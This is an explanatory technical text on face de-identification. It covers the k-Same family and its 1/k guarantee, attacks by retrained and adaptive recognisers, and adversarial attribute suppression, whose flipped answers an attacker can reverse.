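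The holder can satisfy the definition crudely by blacking out every face or by replacing every face with the average of the whole set. Either way, all the images become identical and a recogniser can only guess. Averaging keeps far more of the picture than blacking out. In an example with two faces, the first was at a distance of 2,143 from the average and 14,187 from a black rectangle. The k-Same algorithm averages smaller groups of similar faces to keep even more detail.

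### Four faces with two numbers each

k-Same repeats four steps until no face is left:

1. Choose any face from H.
2. Find the k faces closest to it, counting the face itself.
3. Average those k faces, pixel by pixel.
4. Put k copies of the average into the release and remove the k originals from H.

If fewer than 2k faces remain, they all go into one last group.

Suppose that each face has only two pixels and that k = 2. The program starts with Anna.

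| Person | Original face | Distance from Anna | Released face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (20, 30) | 0 | (22, 32) |
| Ben | (24, 34) | 5.7 | (22, 32) |
| Carla | (70, 60) | 58.3 | (72, 64) |
| David | (74, 68) | 66.0 | (72, 64) |

Ben's face is closest to Anna's, so the program averages the two and uses the result for both. Carla and David form the second group. The holder shuffles the four images before releasing them.

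Now suppose that an attacker has all four originals with names and knows exactly how the program works. Shown a copy of (22, 32), the attacker can work out that it came from Anna or Ben. The two copies are the same list of numbers, however, so no recogniser can treat them differently. If it answers "Anna" to both, it is right once and wrong once. In general, let p_i be the probability that a recogniser, shown a group's released face, names member i. The copy is equally likely to come from any of the k members, so the chance of a correct answer is

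(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k) / k ≤ 1/k,

because the probabilities add up to at most 1. Nothing in this argument depends on how the recogniser works, which is why Newton and colleagues could promise protection even against software that nobody had yet designed. Nor does it depend on the similarity of the averaged faces. Similarity only determines how much detail survives.

As with tables, finding the best grouping takes too long, so k-Same uses a quick approximation. Newton and colleagues wrote two versions, both of which rank neighbours with Eigenfaces, the standard baseline recogniser at the time. Eigenfaces describes a face by how far it departs from the average face along the few directions in which the training faces vary most. k-Same-Pixel averages the original pixels, while k-Same-Eigen averages these compressed descriptions and gives blurrier faces.

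The bound limits the attacker's average success, so a particular member of a group may still be identified every time. For example, if three one-pixel faces have values 0, 1 and 5, their average is 2, and a recogniser that picks the nearest original will name the person with value 1 for all three copies. It is right one time in three, and the other two times it wrongly places that person at the scene. Newton and colleagues warn that an attacker may learn the names of all k members, who can then be "acted upon as a group". The bound also assumes that the picture is the only clue, and they concede that clothes, behaviour or companions may still identify someone.

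### Parrot recognition

Newton and colleagues tested k-Same and several cruder disguises on FERET, a US Army database of 14,126 photographs of 1,199 volunteers, taken from 1993 to 1996. They gave the attacker the easiest possible task, matching each altered image to the photograph it came from. Eigenfaces always succeeded on unaltered images, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the disguise.

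In what they call naive recognition, the attacker compares altered faces with ordinary photographs. In parrot recognition, the attacker applies the same disguise to the known faces and retrains the recogniser on them. With 200 people, these were the percentages of correct matches:

| Disguise | Naive recognition | Parrot recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Bar over the eyes | 2 | 100 |
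| Mask over eyes and nose | 1 | 100 |
| Pixelation | 99 | 100 |
| Whole face blacked out | 0 | 0 |

A bar over the eyes defeats a recogniser trained only on whole faces, but a retrained one can use the mouth, chin and outline, which remain visible. A third attack, reverse recognition, treats the altered faces as the known set and searches it for matches to the original faces. When random values replaced 9,000 of the 13,266 pixels, naive recognition fell to 1%, but reverse recognition still reached 70%.

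In *Model-Based Face De-Identification* (2006), Gross, Sweeney and colleagues automated the parrot attack on pixelation. Their program works out the block size from runs of equal pixels, then pixelates the known faces to match. They tested it on 275 FERET subjects, now with two different photographs of each, and recognition was higher than on unaltered images at every block size except the largest.

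Newton and colleagues tested k-Same on sets of 805 faces, with values of k from 2 to 100. Naive recognition stayed below 1/k throughout, and at k = 100 it was 63% below that bound for k-Same-Pixel and 81% below it for k-Same-Eigen. Reverse and parrot recognition also stayed below 1/k. The experiment used Eigenfaces, a weak recogniser by today's standards, but the proof also covers stronger ones. The experiment could not test the proof's assumptions, because every test set was person-specific and every person in the release was also in the attacker's set.

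### Several photographs of one person

Real collections usually hold more than one image of some people. Suppose Anna appears a second time in the toy set, as (21, 29). Her two photographs are now each other's nearest neighbours, and the program averages them into (20.5, 29.5). The release contains two identical copies, as k = 2 seems to require, but both show Anna. The clinic had the same problem with patients who came twice, and it is worse here because k-Same groups similar images, and the closest match to a photograph of Anna is another photograph of her.

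In 2007 Gross and Sweeney, in *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification*, tested k-Same on Multi-PIE, a Carnegie Mellon database with many photographs of each subject. They applied it to frontal images of 203 people with neutral, surprised and squinting expressions, then matched the results with a simple nearest-neighbour recogniser. The recognition rate stayed far above 1/k as k varied. On a second set, in which the lighting changed instead of the expression, it exceeded 1/k at the lower values of k.

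Counting people instead of rows, the remedy for tables, did not work for face images. Gross and Sweeney report similar results even when k-Same took account of who was in each image. One probable reason is the same kind of overlap that broke the anonymity of the two hospital tables. If one photograph of Anna is averaged with Ben's and another with Carla's, Anna is the only person in both averages.

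Their own remedy, (ε, k)-map, does not use groups. It changes each image as little as possible until the image fits at least k people in a reference set equally well, up to a tolerance ε. In a test with ε = 0 on 249 people, with five differently lit photographs of each, recognition stayed below 1/k. This result is weaker than the k-Same proof because fit depends on a particular model of faces. In their experiment, that model relied on plain image distances, and the recogniser they tested picked the nearest image. With a recogniser that measures similarity differently, one of the k people may fit better than the rest.

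### People outside the set

k-Same also needs the complete set H before it can start. Gross and Sweeney contrast an office building, where the cameras see a known list of employees, with a street corner, where nobody knows in advance who will walk past. On the street corner the holder has to fall back on a reference set of other people's faces.

*FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei and colleagues, 2026), a collection of programs for disguising faces, includes a version of k-Same that by default averages the ten most similar faces in a reference folder. Here k is the number of faces averaged, not the number of people among whom the disguised person can hide, because the program need not give anyone else the same average. A reference set of 200 people allows about 2 × 10^16 different choices of ten. Most of those choices will never arise, but there are enough that every disguised person could get a different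 face.

An attacker with a photograph of a suspect can run the same program on it and see whether the result matches the released face. That face contains none of the suspect's own pixels, so only the choice of neighbours can identify the person. How much that choice reveals depends on the reference set and the quality of the photographs, and because the proof no longer applies, researchers can only find out by experiment.

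### Later variants

Plain averaging also produces poor pictures, because small alignment errors leave a ghostly second outline around the eyes and mouth. k-Same-M, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids this by fitting an adjustable face model to each photograph and running k-Same on the model's numbers instead of on pixels. One set of numbers describes the shape of a mesh laid over the face, and another describes the shading inside it. On 249 Multi-PIE subjects, with neutral faces as the known set and smiling faces as the test, the recognition rate stayed below 1/k and the ghosting disappeared.

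Video adds another difficulty, because k people given the same face are hard to tell apart as they move. According to the survey *Sanitization of Multimedia Content* (2022), k-Diff-furthest addressed this in 2015, a year after k-Same-furthest, which aimed to give perfect protection for any value of k.

*k-Same-Net* (Meden, Emeršič and colleagues, 2017) replaces the averaged face with one generated by a neural network. The method sorts the input photographs into groups of k and pairs each group with k people from a separate set of volunteers. The network, trained on 456 photographs of 57 adults, then generates a face that mixes those k volunteers. Every member of the group receives this artificial identity. The network can also add back each original's expression, age or sex, so that one member of the group smiles and another looks sad.

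Meden and colleagues state that the 1/k bound holds only if each person has a single image and expressions do not help to identify anyone. The second condition is hard to meet. The proof for k-Same requires the copies to be identical, but these copies differ in expression. An attacker who has the original photographs, as in reverse recognition, can match the smiling copy to the person who smiled. With k = 2 and two different expressions, this raises the chance of a correct match from one half to certainty. Meden and colleagues showed example pictures but did not test a recogniser.

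The survey *Face De-identification* (2024) lists k-anonymity as the privacy principle of at least fourteen methods, ranging from k-Same to generative networks from 2021 and 2022. One of them, *k-Same-Siamese-GAN* (2019), combines the 1/k bound used for tables with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate faces that a second cannot distinguish from photographs.

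In some of these methods k has changed its meaning again. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding Among Your Neighbors*, first predict attributes of a face, such as hair colour, sex and beard. They then find its k nearest neighbours in a random sample of other faces and let the neighbours vote on 13 attributes. A GAN edits the original photograph to fit the outcome. Cao and colleagues object that k-anonymity alone is open to the attacks known from tables, so they add differential privacy to the vote. An attribute with v votes out of k wins with probability

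e^(εv/2Δ) / (e^(εv/2Δ) + e^(ε(k−v)/2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that one neighbour can change the count. If eight of ten neighbours are male, ε = 1 and Δ = 2, the edited face will be male with a probability of about 82%.

The randomness limits each neighbour's influence, which protects the people in the sample. It does not limit how much of the subject's own face survives, because the editing network works from the original photograph. People with different faces will generally receive different pictures, so no group of k people shares the same picture.

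Other generative methods do not use k at all. Barattin, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute-preserving Face Dataset Anonymization via Latent Code Optimization*, start from an artificial face that resembles the original. They adjust it so that its identity is a chosen distance from the original's, as measured by ArcFace, a widely used deep-learning recogniser, while its attributes stay as close as possible. The result looks much better than an average of ten faces, but the protection depends on a single recogniser's measure of how much the two faces differ.

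### Retraining the recogniser

Without a proof, confidence in the protection depends on how hard testers try to break it. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2023), Hanisch, Todt and colleagues examined 49 papers on hiding identity in faces, voices, gait and other bodily data. All 49 trained the recogniser on clear data. Only eight also trained it on anonymised data, as in the parrot attack, which dates from 2003. The other 41 in effect assumed an attacker who did not know about the protection.

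Hanisch and colleagues repeated the test with an adaptive attacker, who knows the protection method and adjusts or retrains the recogniser against it. They disguised photographs of 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA collection with each of several methods, and retrained the ArcFace recogniser on disguised photographs of 9,000 other people. Off-the-shelf recognisers had identified fewer than 30% of the disguised images for all but one method. The retrained ArcFace identified more than 60% of the blurred faces, and fewer than 30% of the disguised images for only three methods.

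k-Same-Pixel was one of the three, and it gave the lowest recognition rates of all. Retraining made almost no difference to it. Hanisch and colleagues had run it with k = 10 and a reference set of 200 other people, so, as they note, its formal guarantee did not apply. Averaging ten strangers evidently destroys much of what a recogniser needs even without the proof. They had chosen the settings of each method so that recognition started low, however, and they warn against reading the results as a fair ranking.

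The protection also weakened when the attacker had fewer candidates, for example because a device number or location had already narrowed the search. With three candidates picked at random, the recogniser identified about 60% of the k-Same images, compared with 33% by guessing. With three candidates chosen because they were easy to tell apart, it identified about 90%. Such a result would have been impossible if ten candidates had shared each image, but there were only three.

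An attacker can also try to restore the clear face before running a recogniser on it. Todt and colleagues tested this in *Fantômas* (2022) and found that most of the methods they examined were at least partly reversible. *SEBA* (2024), a testing framework for all kinds of biometric data, includes both retraining and restoration. Restoration does not help against k-Same on a closed, person-specific set, because the k copies are identical and a network can only restore them all to the same face.

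More recent methods have performed poorly. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) tested them on 192 subjects hidden in a gallery of 107,676 images. Against TIP-IM, which makes slight changes to a photograph to mislead recognisers, the top match was correct in 3% of cases before the attack and in 90% after training on protected images. The same attack reached 48% against a second method, WDP. With a third, PerceptFace, someone who had one protected photograph of a person could find another of the same person in 92% of cases without any attack.

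Even so, testing against recognisers that have not trained on disguised faces remains common. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on disguising faces and found over 60 datasets and 20 measures of success. It proposes a common benchmark with 99,928 images of 2,069 people. The benchmark's privacy score is the average dissimilarity between the original and the disguised face, as measured by three pretrained recognisers. Using three recognisers makes the test harder to pass than using one, but none has trained on disguised faces, so the score measures naive recognition.

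### Groups that share an attribute

Even where the 1/k bound holds, it covers only identity. The same reasoning gives a separate bound for attributes. A recogniser has to give one answer for all k copies, so if n_s members of the group have value s, it can be right about at most

max n_s / k

of them. In a group of ten with seven women, it can guess the sex of seven people correctly by answering "woman" every time. When all ten are women, it can be right about everyone. Increasing k lowers the bound on identity but has no necessary effect on this one.

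Faces with similar pixels often share sex, age and skin tone, so ordinary k-Same already tends to form groups that are uniform in these attributes. k-Same-Select ensures uniformity in a chosen attribute, such as sex or expression, by dividing the faces by that attribute and then running k-Same separately in each part. Gross, Airoldi and colleagues introduced it in *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification* (2005) after noticing that averaging could turn a neutral face into a smiling one, which spoils the image for research on expressions.

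In the toy set, dividing by sex puts Anna with Carla and Ben with David. The released faces become (45, 45) and (49, 51). An attacker still has only a one in two chance of naming the right person, but now knows the sex of everyone in each group. When Anna shared a face with Ben, the attacker had to guess the sex too. Dividing by sex also loses detail, since Anna's released face is now about 29 from her original instead of 2.8.

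Gross and colleagues tested the method on FERET, with Eigenfaces-style matching and with FaceIt, a leading commercial recogniser of the time. Recognition stayed below 1/k for both. They also trained classifiers to read sex and expression from the altered images. The classifiers did worse as blurring, pixelation or plain k-Same grew stronger, but better with k-Same-Select. Gross and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging within a class, which smooths out individual differences and leaves what its members share.

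They count this as success, which it is for a researcher who wants to know how many people on a platform are smiling. In a table, grouping people who share a sensitive value in this way would leave that value open to a homogeneity attack. If a hospital released photographs of patients with a disease that shows in the face, and grouped them by diagnosis so that the signs would survive the averaging, each picture would disclose the diagnosis of all k people behind it, even though the 1/k bound on re-identification still held. The hospital could mix healthy and ill patients in every group, but the signs that the researchers wanted to study would fade.

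Most later work has shared the researchers' aim of preserving attributes in the disguised face. Wei and colleagues' benchmark, for example, gives a method a higher score if software estimates the same age, sex and ethnicity from the disguised face as from the original. For video, the score also rises if software can still measure the person's heart rate from tiny changes in skin colour. Attribute suppression has the opposite aim, altering an image so that a classifier misreads a chosen attribute.

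## Hiding chosen attributes in a face image

Some people want software to recognise them without learning anything else about them. A driving-licence photograph has to show who the driver is, but that does not require sorting the stored photographs by age or ethnicity. Tools that disguise a face do not help, because they remove the identity and usually leave the attributes readable. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight recent tools in *Invisible-Face* and found that fewer than 3% of the disguises also hid the attributes.

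Early methods of attribute suppression blended a face with one of the opposite sex. Asem Othman and Arun Ross did this in 2014, which brought sex classifiers close to chance but also made the faces much harder for software to match. At a false match rate of 0.1%, face-matching programs accepted 76.3% of genuine pairs when the photographs were unaltered and 9.1% after blending, according to *FlowSAN* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2019).

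In *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Chhabra, Singh and colleagues wanted to alter the picture so little that a viewer would not notice. They used an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern added to the pixels and calculated to make a particular neural network give a wrong answer.

### Choosing the pattern

The user names the attributes to suppress and the attributes to preserve. For each one, the program fixes a target answer. The target for a preserved attribute is the answer the classifier gave to the original photograph, and the target for a suppressed attribute is any other answer. If I is the original and T the protected version, the program looks for the T that minimises

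f(T) + ‖I − T‖².

The second term adds up the squared differences between corresponding pixels, so it keeps T looking like I. The first term measures how far the classifier is from giving the target answers. Each attribute contributes

max{−c, (highest probability of any other answer) − (probability of the target answer)},

and f(T) is the sum of these contributions. Suppose that the classifier gives a man's photograph a probability of 0.9 for "male" and 0.1 for "female". With "female" as the target, the contribution is 0.8. Once the pattern has moved the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55, it is −0.1. With c = 0.1, a bigger lead for "female" would earn nothing more, and the program has no reason to disturb the picture further.

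To keep the person recognisable, Chhabra and colleagues add a third term, the distance between the lists of numbers that a face-recognition network produces for the pictures I and T.

The search needs white-box access, meaning access to the classifier's internal weights. The program uses the weights to calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel would lower the total. It nudges all the pixels accordingly and repeats this up to 10,000 times, while a mathematical function keeps each value within the range of a valid image.

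The preserved attributes need their own terms because changing one attribute can change others. Chhabra and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Andras Rozsa and colleagues flipped the answer for "wearing lipstick", and the answers for "attractive" and "heavy makeup" flipped too.

### What the tests showed

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the VGGFace network to classify attributes and altered only photographs that it had classified correctly. The photographs came from three collections: 3,706 webcam pictures from MUCT, which covers 276 people; 19,962 celebrity pictures from CelebA; and one picture from each of 6,000 pairs in LFWcrop.

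On CelebA they suppressed three attributes at once. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the classifier read correctly.

| Attribute and true value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sex: male | 87.70 | 3.89 |
| Sex: not male | 80.36 | 0 |
| Smiling | 64.59 | 0.02 |
| Not smiling | 75.34 | 0.10 |
| "Attractive" | 89.31 | 0.28 |
| Not "attractive" | 71.59 | 0.41 |

In a second test they suppressed the same three attributes and preserved "heavy makeup" and "high cheekbones". The classifier's scores for the three suppressed attributes crossed its decision threshold, while its scores for the two preserved attributes stayed the same.

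People also remained identifiable in the altered photographs. Chhabra and colleagues suppressed sex in photographs from MUCT and LFWcrop, then matched the results against originals with OpenFace, which had supplied the identity term, and VGGFace, which had not. Both recognisers did almost as well as on unaltered photographs.

### A different k

Chhabra and colleagues ask whether they can "anonymize certain attributes for privacy preservation", relate the question to k-anonymity and cite Sweeney. They note one difference, that they suppress some attributes and retain the rest. Their work uses almost nothing of the k-anonymity criterion beyond the letter k, which in their title stands for a number of attributes.

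| | k-anonymity for faces (k-Same) | Attribute suppression (Chhabra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | Which person a released picture shows | Chosen attributes, such as sex |
| From whom | Every viewer and every recogniser | One classifier whose weights the program has |
| What k counts | People who share one released picture | Attributes that the program handles |
| What is proved | At most a 1/k chance of a correct match, if the set is closed and each person has one picture | Nothing; the evidence is test results |

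The method of Chhabra and colleagues gives each person their own altered image, which a face recogniser is still supposed to match to them. Because people are not placed in groups, there is no 1/k bound on the chance of identifying someone. Hiding five attributes instead of one makes nobody harder to identify, but it makes the program's task harder, because one faint pattern has to satisfy five conditions.

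The letter cannot stand for a limit on attribute inference either. With one suppressed attribute, 1/k would be 100%.

### When every answer is wrong

Chhabra and colleagues count a misread attribute as a success, and on MUCT they succeeded completely.

| | Read as male | Read as female |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 1,828 photographs of men | 1,741 | 87 |
| Before: 1,878 photographs of women | 252 | 1,626 |
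| After: 1,828 photographs of men | 0 | 1,828 |
| After: 1,878 photographs of women | 1,878 | 0 |

Before protection, the classifier classified sex correctly in 3,367 (1,741 + 1,626) of 3,706 photographs, or 90.9%. Afterwards it was wrong in all 3,706, so an attacker who knows this can reverse every label and be right every time.

The attacker now does better than with the unprotected photographs. The classifier had misread 339 of those, which gave them some accidental protection. The program used each person's true sex to alter the pictures so that the classifier got every one wrong. Reversing the classifier's answers therefore reveals the true sex in every picture, including the 339 it used to misread.

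The same happens on CelebA. With its answers reversed, the classifier recognises 96.11% of men and 100% of women, up from 87.70% and 80.36%. The gain is larger for smiles, from 64.59% to 99.98%.

The attacker can easily learn the rule, because the method is public and anybody can run the classifier on protected photographs of a few people whose sex is known. If each answer were equally likely to be right or wrong, ten wrong answers in a row would occur once in 1,024 tries, so such a run would suggest that the protection reverses the classifier's answers.

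What matters is how well an attacker can do with the classifier's answers, whatever the answers say. Let n(s, y) be the number of photographs with true value s and answer y, and N the total. An attacker who knows these counts names, for each answer, the true value that most often goes with it. The share of correct guesses is then

Σ_y max_s n(s, y) / N.

For a two-valued attribute, an attacker's accuracy can always reach at least the base rate, the share of the more common value. In MUCT, 1,878 of 3,706 photographs show women, so an attacker who always guesses "female" is right 50.7% of the time. Protection is best when the classifier's answers don't help the attacker beat the base rate. A classifier with an error rate near 100% is as useful to the attacker as one with an error rate near zero, because the attacker can reverse its answers.

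Chhabra and colleagues compare their result with that of a method Vahid Mirjalili and Ross published in 2017. The classifier was right on 842 of 3,600 MUCT photographs with the older method and on none of 3,706 with the newer one. But the older method protects better against an attacker who reverses the classifier's answers. Such an attacker is right 76.6% of the time against the older method and 100% of the time against the newer one.

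### Aiming for a guess

Mirjalili and colleagues state in *FlowSAN* that the desired result is nearly random prediction. They measure this partly by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. At 0.5 the scores contain no information about sex, but at 0 they contain as much information as they do at 1.

Mirjalili and colleagues' program passes a photograph through several altering networks in turn. Averaged over six sex classifiers not used in training the networks, the error rate was 10% on the original photographs, 49% after three networks and 64% after five. An attacker who reverses the answers after five networks errs only 36% of the time, so the last two networks reduce the protection. They also damage recognition, lowering the share of genuine pairs accepted from 61.9% to 35.4%. Mirjalili and colleagues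 recommend stopping at three.

*InfoScrub* (2020) handles the two aims in separate stages, first inverting the attribute and then making a classifier as uncertain about it as possible. The second stage fully succeeds when the classifier gives each answer a probability of 0.5. *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy With Mutual Information Based Image* (2024) makes a similar distinction for templates, the lists of numbers that recognition networks compute from faces. One test checks whether the method fools a given sex classifier, and another checks whether the distributions for men and women have become harder to separate.

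Chhabra and colleagues' program accepts any target answer, so it could also make the classifier's answers random. The holder could toss a coin for each photograph to choose "male" or "female" as the target. Both answers would then be equally common among men and women, and the accuracy of an attacker relying on them would fall back to 50.7%. However, if the classifier already gives the target answer with a sufficient lead, the formula leaves the picture unchanged. An attacker who can detect which pictures were altered would trust the answers for unaltered pictures and reverse the rest. To prevent this, the holder would have to alter every picture in a way that does not depend on whether its answer changed.

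Accuracy is a poor measure of protection when one value of an attribute is rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 people have a syndrome that shows in the face. After protection, a classifier labels eight of the ten and 99 of the other 990 as ill. The attacker cannot beat the 99% accuracy of calling everyone healthy, so protection seems complete. Yet a person labeled ill has an 8 in 107 chance (7.5%) of having the syndrome, up from 1% beforehand. The t-closeness criterion for tables was a response to the same kind of shift. Comparing the rates at which the classifier labels people ill, 80% of those with the syndrome and 10% of those without it, reveals the leak.

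Attributes with more than two values are harder to reverse. Yang and colleagues make this point in defence of *Invisible-Face*, which they tested on age bands and five categories of race as well as sex. If race is always misread and the five categories are equally common, a wrong answer rules out one category and raises the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%. The attacker gains much more if the pattern tends to turn one particular category into another, because the counts n(s, y) then show which true value corresponds to each answer.

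Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the alteration could in theory reverse the classifier's answers for two-valued attributes. They reply that their method also lowers the classifier's confidence, which makes this harder, especially for an attacker without access to the model. However, they count a photograph as protected when the classifier misreads every chosen attribute, regardless of its confidence. In one test with ten yes-or-no attributes from CelebA, including "male", "young", "chubby" and "eyeglasses", the success rate stayed above 86%. An attacker who used the same classifier and reversed all ten answers would therefore get every attribute right for more than 86% of the people.

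### What the picture still gives away

Suppression changes the classifier's answer, but the same fact can still be learned from the photograph in other ways, most simply by looking at it. Yang and colleagues accept that sex often remains obvious to a human viewer. They are concerned with an attacker who collects shared photographs in bulk and profiles people by machine, for example to target political advertisements. Suppression may still be worthwhile against that attacker, since nobody is going to look at millions of photographs.

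A hidden attribute can also be recovered through the person's identity, which the method deliberately preserves. A recogniser that can match the face to a name also links the picture to every record under that name, such as a voter list that gives the person's sex. k-anonymity is meant to prevent this link. Chhabra and colleagues leave it intact and hide the attribute in the image, which helps only if the attribute isn't recorded anywhere else.

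The preserved attributes may also reveal the suppressed ones. In the test with five attributes, "heavy makeup" stayed readable while sex did not. Most people who wear heavy makeup are women, so an attacker can guess sex from the makeup answer. Likewise, "high cheekbones" stayed readable while "smiling" did not, and a smile lifts the cheeks. Chhabra and colleagues did not test how well the two preserved answers predict the three suppressed ones. The same question arises when a data holder deletes a sensitive column from a table but releases a closely related one.

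### Spreading the true answer over K places

An adversarial perturbation is made as faint as possible, so when a classifier ranks many possible answers, the perturbation usually changes only the top of the ranking, enough to put a wrong answer first. The true answer often ranks just below it. Mygdalis, Tefas and Pitas (2021), in *Introducing K-Anonymity Principles to Adversarial Attacks for Privacy Protection in Image Classification*, argue that an attacker could recover the true answer by applying simple rules to the ranking.

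Their remedy goes back to a method they had published a year earlier in *K-Anonymity inspired adversarial attack and multiple one-class classification defense* (2020). The method is called an attack because its target is the classifier, though its purpose here is to protect the person in the picture. The usual attack searches for a faint pattern that makes the classifier misread the picture. This method also requires that, over many pictures, the true answer be spread evenly over K different places in the classifier's ranking. A further term keeps the altered picture similar to the original. Lecture slides on the method, *Face De-identification for privacy protection* (2021), state the condition in terms of k-anonymity, requiring that the probability of finding the true identity at any given place in the ranking be less than 1/k.

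Suppose a classifier ranks the names of 100 employees as matches for each of 1,000 protected photographs. If an ordinary perturbation leaves the true name in second place in 900 of them, an attacker who always picks the second name is right 90% of the time. If the new method spreads the true names evenly over places two to six, each place holds the true name in 200 photographs, and an attacker who always picks any one of those places is right 20% of the time.

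This is closer to Sweeney's idea than counting attributes is, because K again measures the attacker's uncertainty among candidates. However, the candidates are places in one classifier's output, and no two people share a picture. The condition is a goal for the optimisation, and Mygdalis and colleagues report reaching it with the classifiers and pictures they tried. Unlike the k-Same bound, this result does not carry over to every recogniser, because another network, or the same network after further training, may rank the names differently.

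The attacker can also use the ranking to cut the 100 employees in the example down to five, because places two to six always contain the true name. With two protected photographs of the same person, the attacker can compare the two lists of five and keep only the names on both, as in Ganta and colleagues' intersection attack on tables. Mygdalis and colleagues' condition does not rule this out because it applies to one photograph at a time.

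The method cannot solve the flipping problem for sex because the classifier ranks only two answers. The method requires the classifier to be wrong about every picture, so the true answer always ranks second. The true answer would rank first as often as second only if the classifier were right half the time.

The 2020 paper also describes a countermeasure that replaces the network's last layer with a set of classifiers, each trained to recognise a single class. This increases the amount of noise needed to deceive the network. The paper presents it as a defence of the classifier, but an attacker could also use it to recognise attributes in protected photographs.

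### Facial attributes as columns of a table

Li and Lin (2019), in *AnonymousNet*, apply the vocabulary of table anonymisation to face images. They treat attributes such as "eyeglasses", "pointy nose" and "oval face" as quasi-identifiers, and describe k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness as measures of how private a face is. They aim to change who the person appears to be by changing such attributes.

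The system has four stages:

1. A neural network reads 40 yes-or-no attributes from the photograph.
2. An algorithm decides which attributes to keep and which to reverse.
3. A GAN edits the photograph to fit the new list.
4. The system adds a faint adversarial pattern, meant to mislead recognisers.

Li and Lin explain the second stage with a database of two people. If both are men, changing the sex of either does nothing for privacy, because an attacker cannot use sex to tell them apart. If only one has black hair, an attacker can tell them apart by hair colour, so the system should give both the same hair colour, which applies k-anonymity to that attribute with k = 2.

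Li and Lin's algorithm handles one attribute at a time, comparing its distribution in the data with its distribution in the real world. If the distance between the two is at most a threshold t, the algorithm keeps the attribute, and otherwise it reverses it. At the end it changes some attributes at random, a step Li and Lin describe as working toward differential privacy, though they give no proof.

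This procedure does not form groups or count how many people share a list of attributes, so it uses neither k nor l. Li and Lin trained the system on CelebA, which labels each of its 202,599 photographs with 40 attributes. With that many attributes, many combinations are likely to remain unique, as they did in the EdX table.

The threshold t also does not work as it does in t-closeness. For a yes-or-no attribute, the distance between two distributions is the difference between their shares of "yes". Suppose that 60% of the faces are male, the real-world share is 50%, and t = 0.05. The distance is 0.1, which exceeds t, so the algorithm reverses the attribute. Now 40% of the faces are male, and the distance is still 0.1. Reversal brings the share closer to the real one only in some cases. Where it applies to everyone, an attacker can undo it by reversing the attribute again, and only the random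 changes at the end hinder this.

Li and Lin also cite the 1/k guarantee, but it holds only against an attacker who knows nothing about a person beyond the quasi-identifiers. Someone with a photograph of the person can see the whole face, including features that none of the 40 attributes describes. The GAN edits the original photograph, as Cao and colleagues' later method does, so even two people with identical attribute lists get different pictures.

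The evidence in *AnonymousNet* consists of example pictures and image-quality scores. In one pair, the edited face differs from the original in hair colour, lip colour, sex and age but has the same eye size. In another, only the sex differs. Li and Lin report that their pictures look natural, and they warn that the quality scores, some of them lower than those for blurring, do not match human perception well. They observed that age and sex do more to make a face distinguishable than cheekbone height does, which suggests that 40 equally weighted attributes describe a person crudely. They did not test whether a recogniser could still identify anyone from the edited faces, and they left tests of the adversarial pattern against other networks to future work.

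## Whether hidden attributes stay hidden from a new classifier

A pattern that makes one sex classifier fail protects people only from an attacker who uses that classifier. An attacker can instead use a different classifier, train one on protected photographs, or remove the pattern first. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020) applied this principle to attribute suppression in *Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They concluded that most earlier work, including that of Chhabra and colleagues, had assumed an attacker with limited resources and little knowledge of the protection.

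An invented example shows why the attacker's accuracy comes back. Suppose a photograph consists of two measurements, brow and jaw. Both are positive for men and negative for women, by an amount that varies from person to person. Classifier A uses only the brow and answers "male" if it is positive. Classifier B does the same with the jaw. To protect against A, a program changes every man's brow to −0.1 and every woman's to +0.1, and leaves the jaws unchanged.

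| Attacker | What the attacker does | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the targeted classifier | Runs A on the protected photograph | 0% |
| Uses an unseen classifier | Runs B on the protected photograph | 100% |
| Retrains | Trains A on protected photographs, so that it learns that a negative brow now means "male" | 100% |
| Undoes the protection | Erases the brow, estimates it from the jaw, then runs the original A | 100% |

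If the program instead set every brow to zero, a classifier could still learn sex from the jaw. If it set every jaw to zero too, nobody could read anyone's sex, but all faces would be identical and no recogniser could tell two people apart. Real faces have far more than two measurements, so real methods fall somewhere between these extremes.

### An unseen classifier

Yang and colleagues measured how well protection carries over from one classifier to another. They computed protective patterns using one of six image networks and tested them on the other five. Success again meant that the classifier misread every chosen attribute, here sex, age band and race. Nearly all the methods they compared did well against the network used to compute the patterns. On the other five, adapted versions of three tools for hiding identity lost between 50% and 62.5% of their success rate, and the remaining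 earlier methods that add a pattern lost more than 60%.

Yang and colleagues' own method, Invisible-Face, lost 17.2%. It computes the most misleading change for the photograph and for ten slightly altered copies, smooths out the differences, and averages over the attributes, so the pattern depends less on the peculiarities of one network.

They then tried about 6,000 photographs on four commercial services, Baidu Brain, Tencent Cloud, Aliyun and Face++, whose networks they could not inspect. The method of Chhabra and colleagues did poorly. Invisible-Face had a moderate success rate, the highest of any method that adds a pattern. Collaborative Diffusion, which redraws the face with a generative model, did best of all. However, methods of that kind change the face a great deal, scoring 0.5 or lower on a measure of structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

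Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross designed their semi-adversarial networks to hide a person's sex even from classifiers not used in training. Each network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and draws it again. Training adjusts the network so that a sex classifier fails on the redrawn face while a face matcher still succeeds. A network trained against one classifier may learn only that classifier's weaknesses, so the researchers combined several networks, first as an ensemble and then as a chain called FlowSAN. FlowSAN generalized to unseen classifiers better than a single network did.

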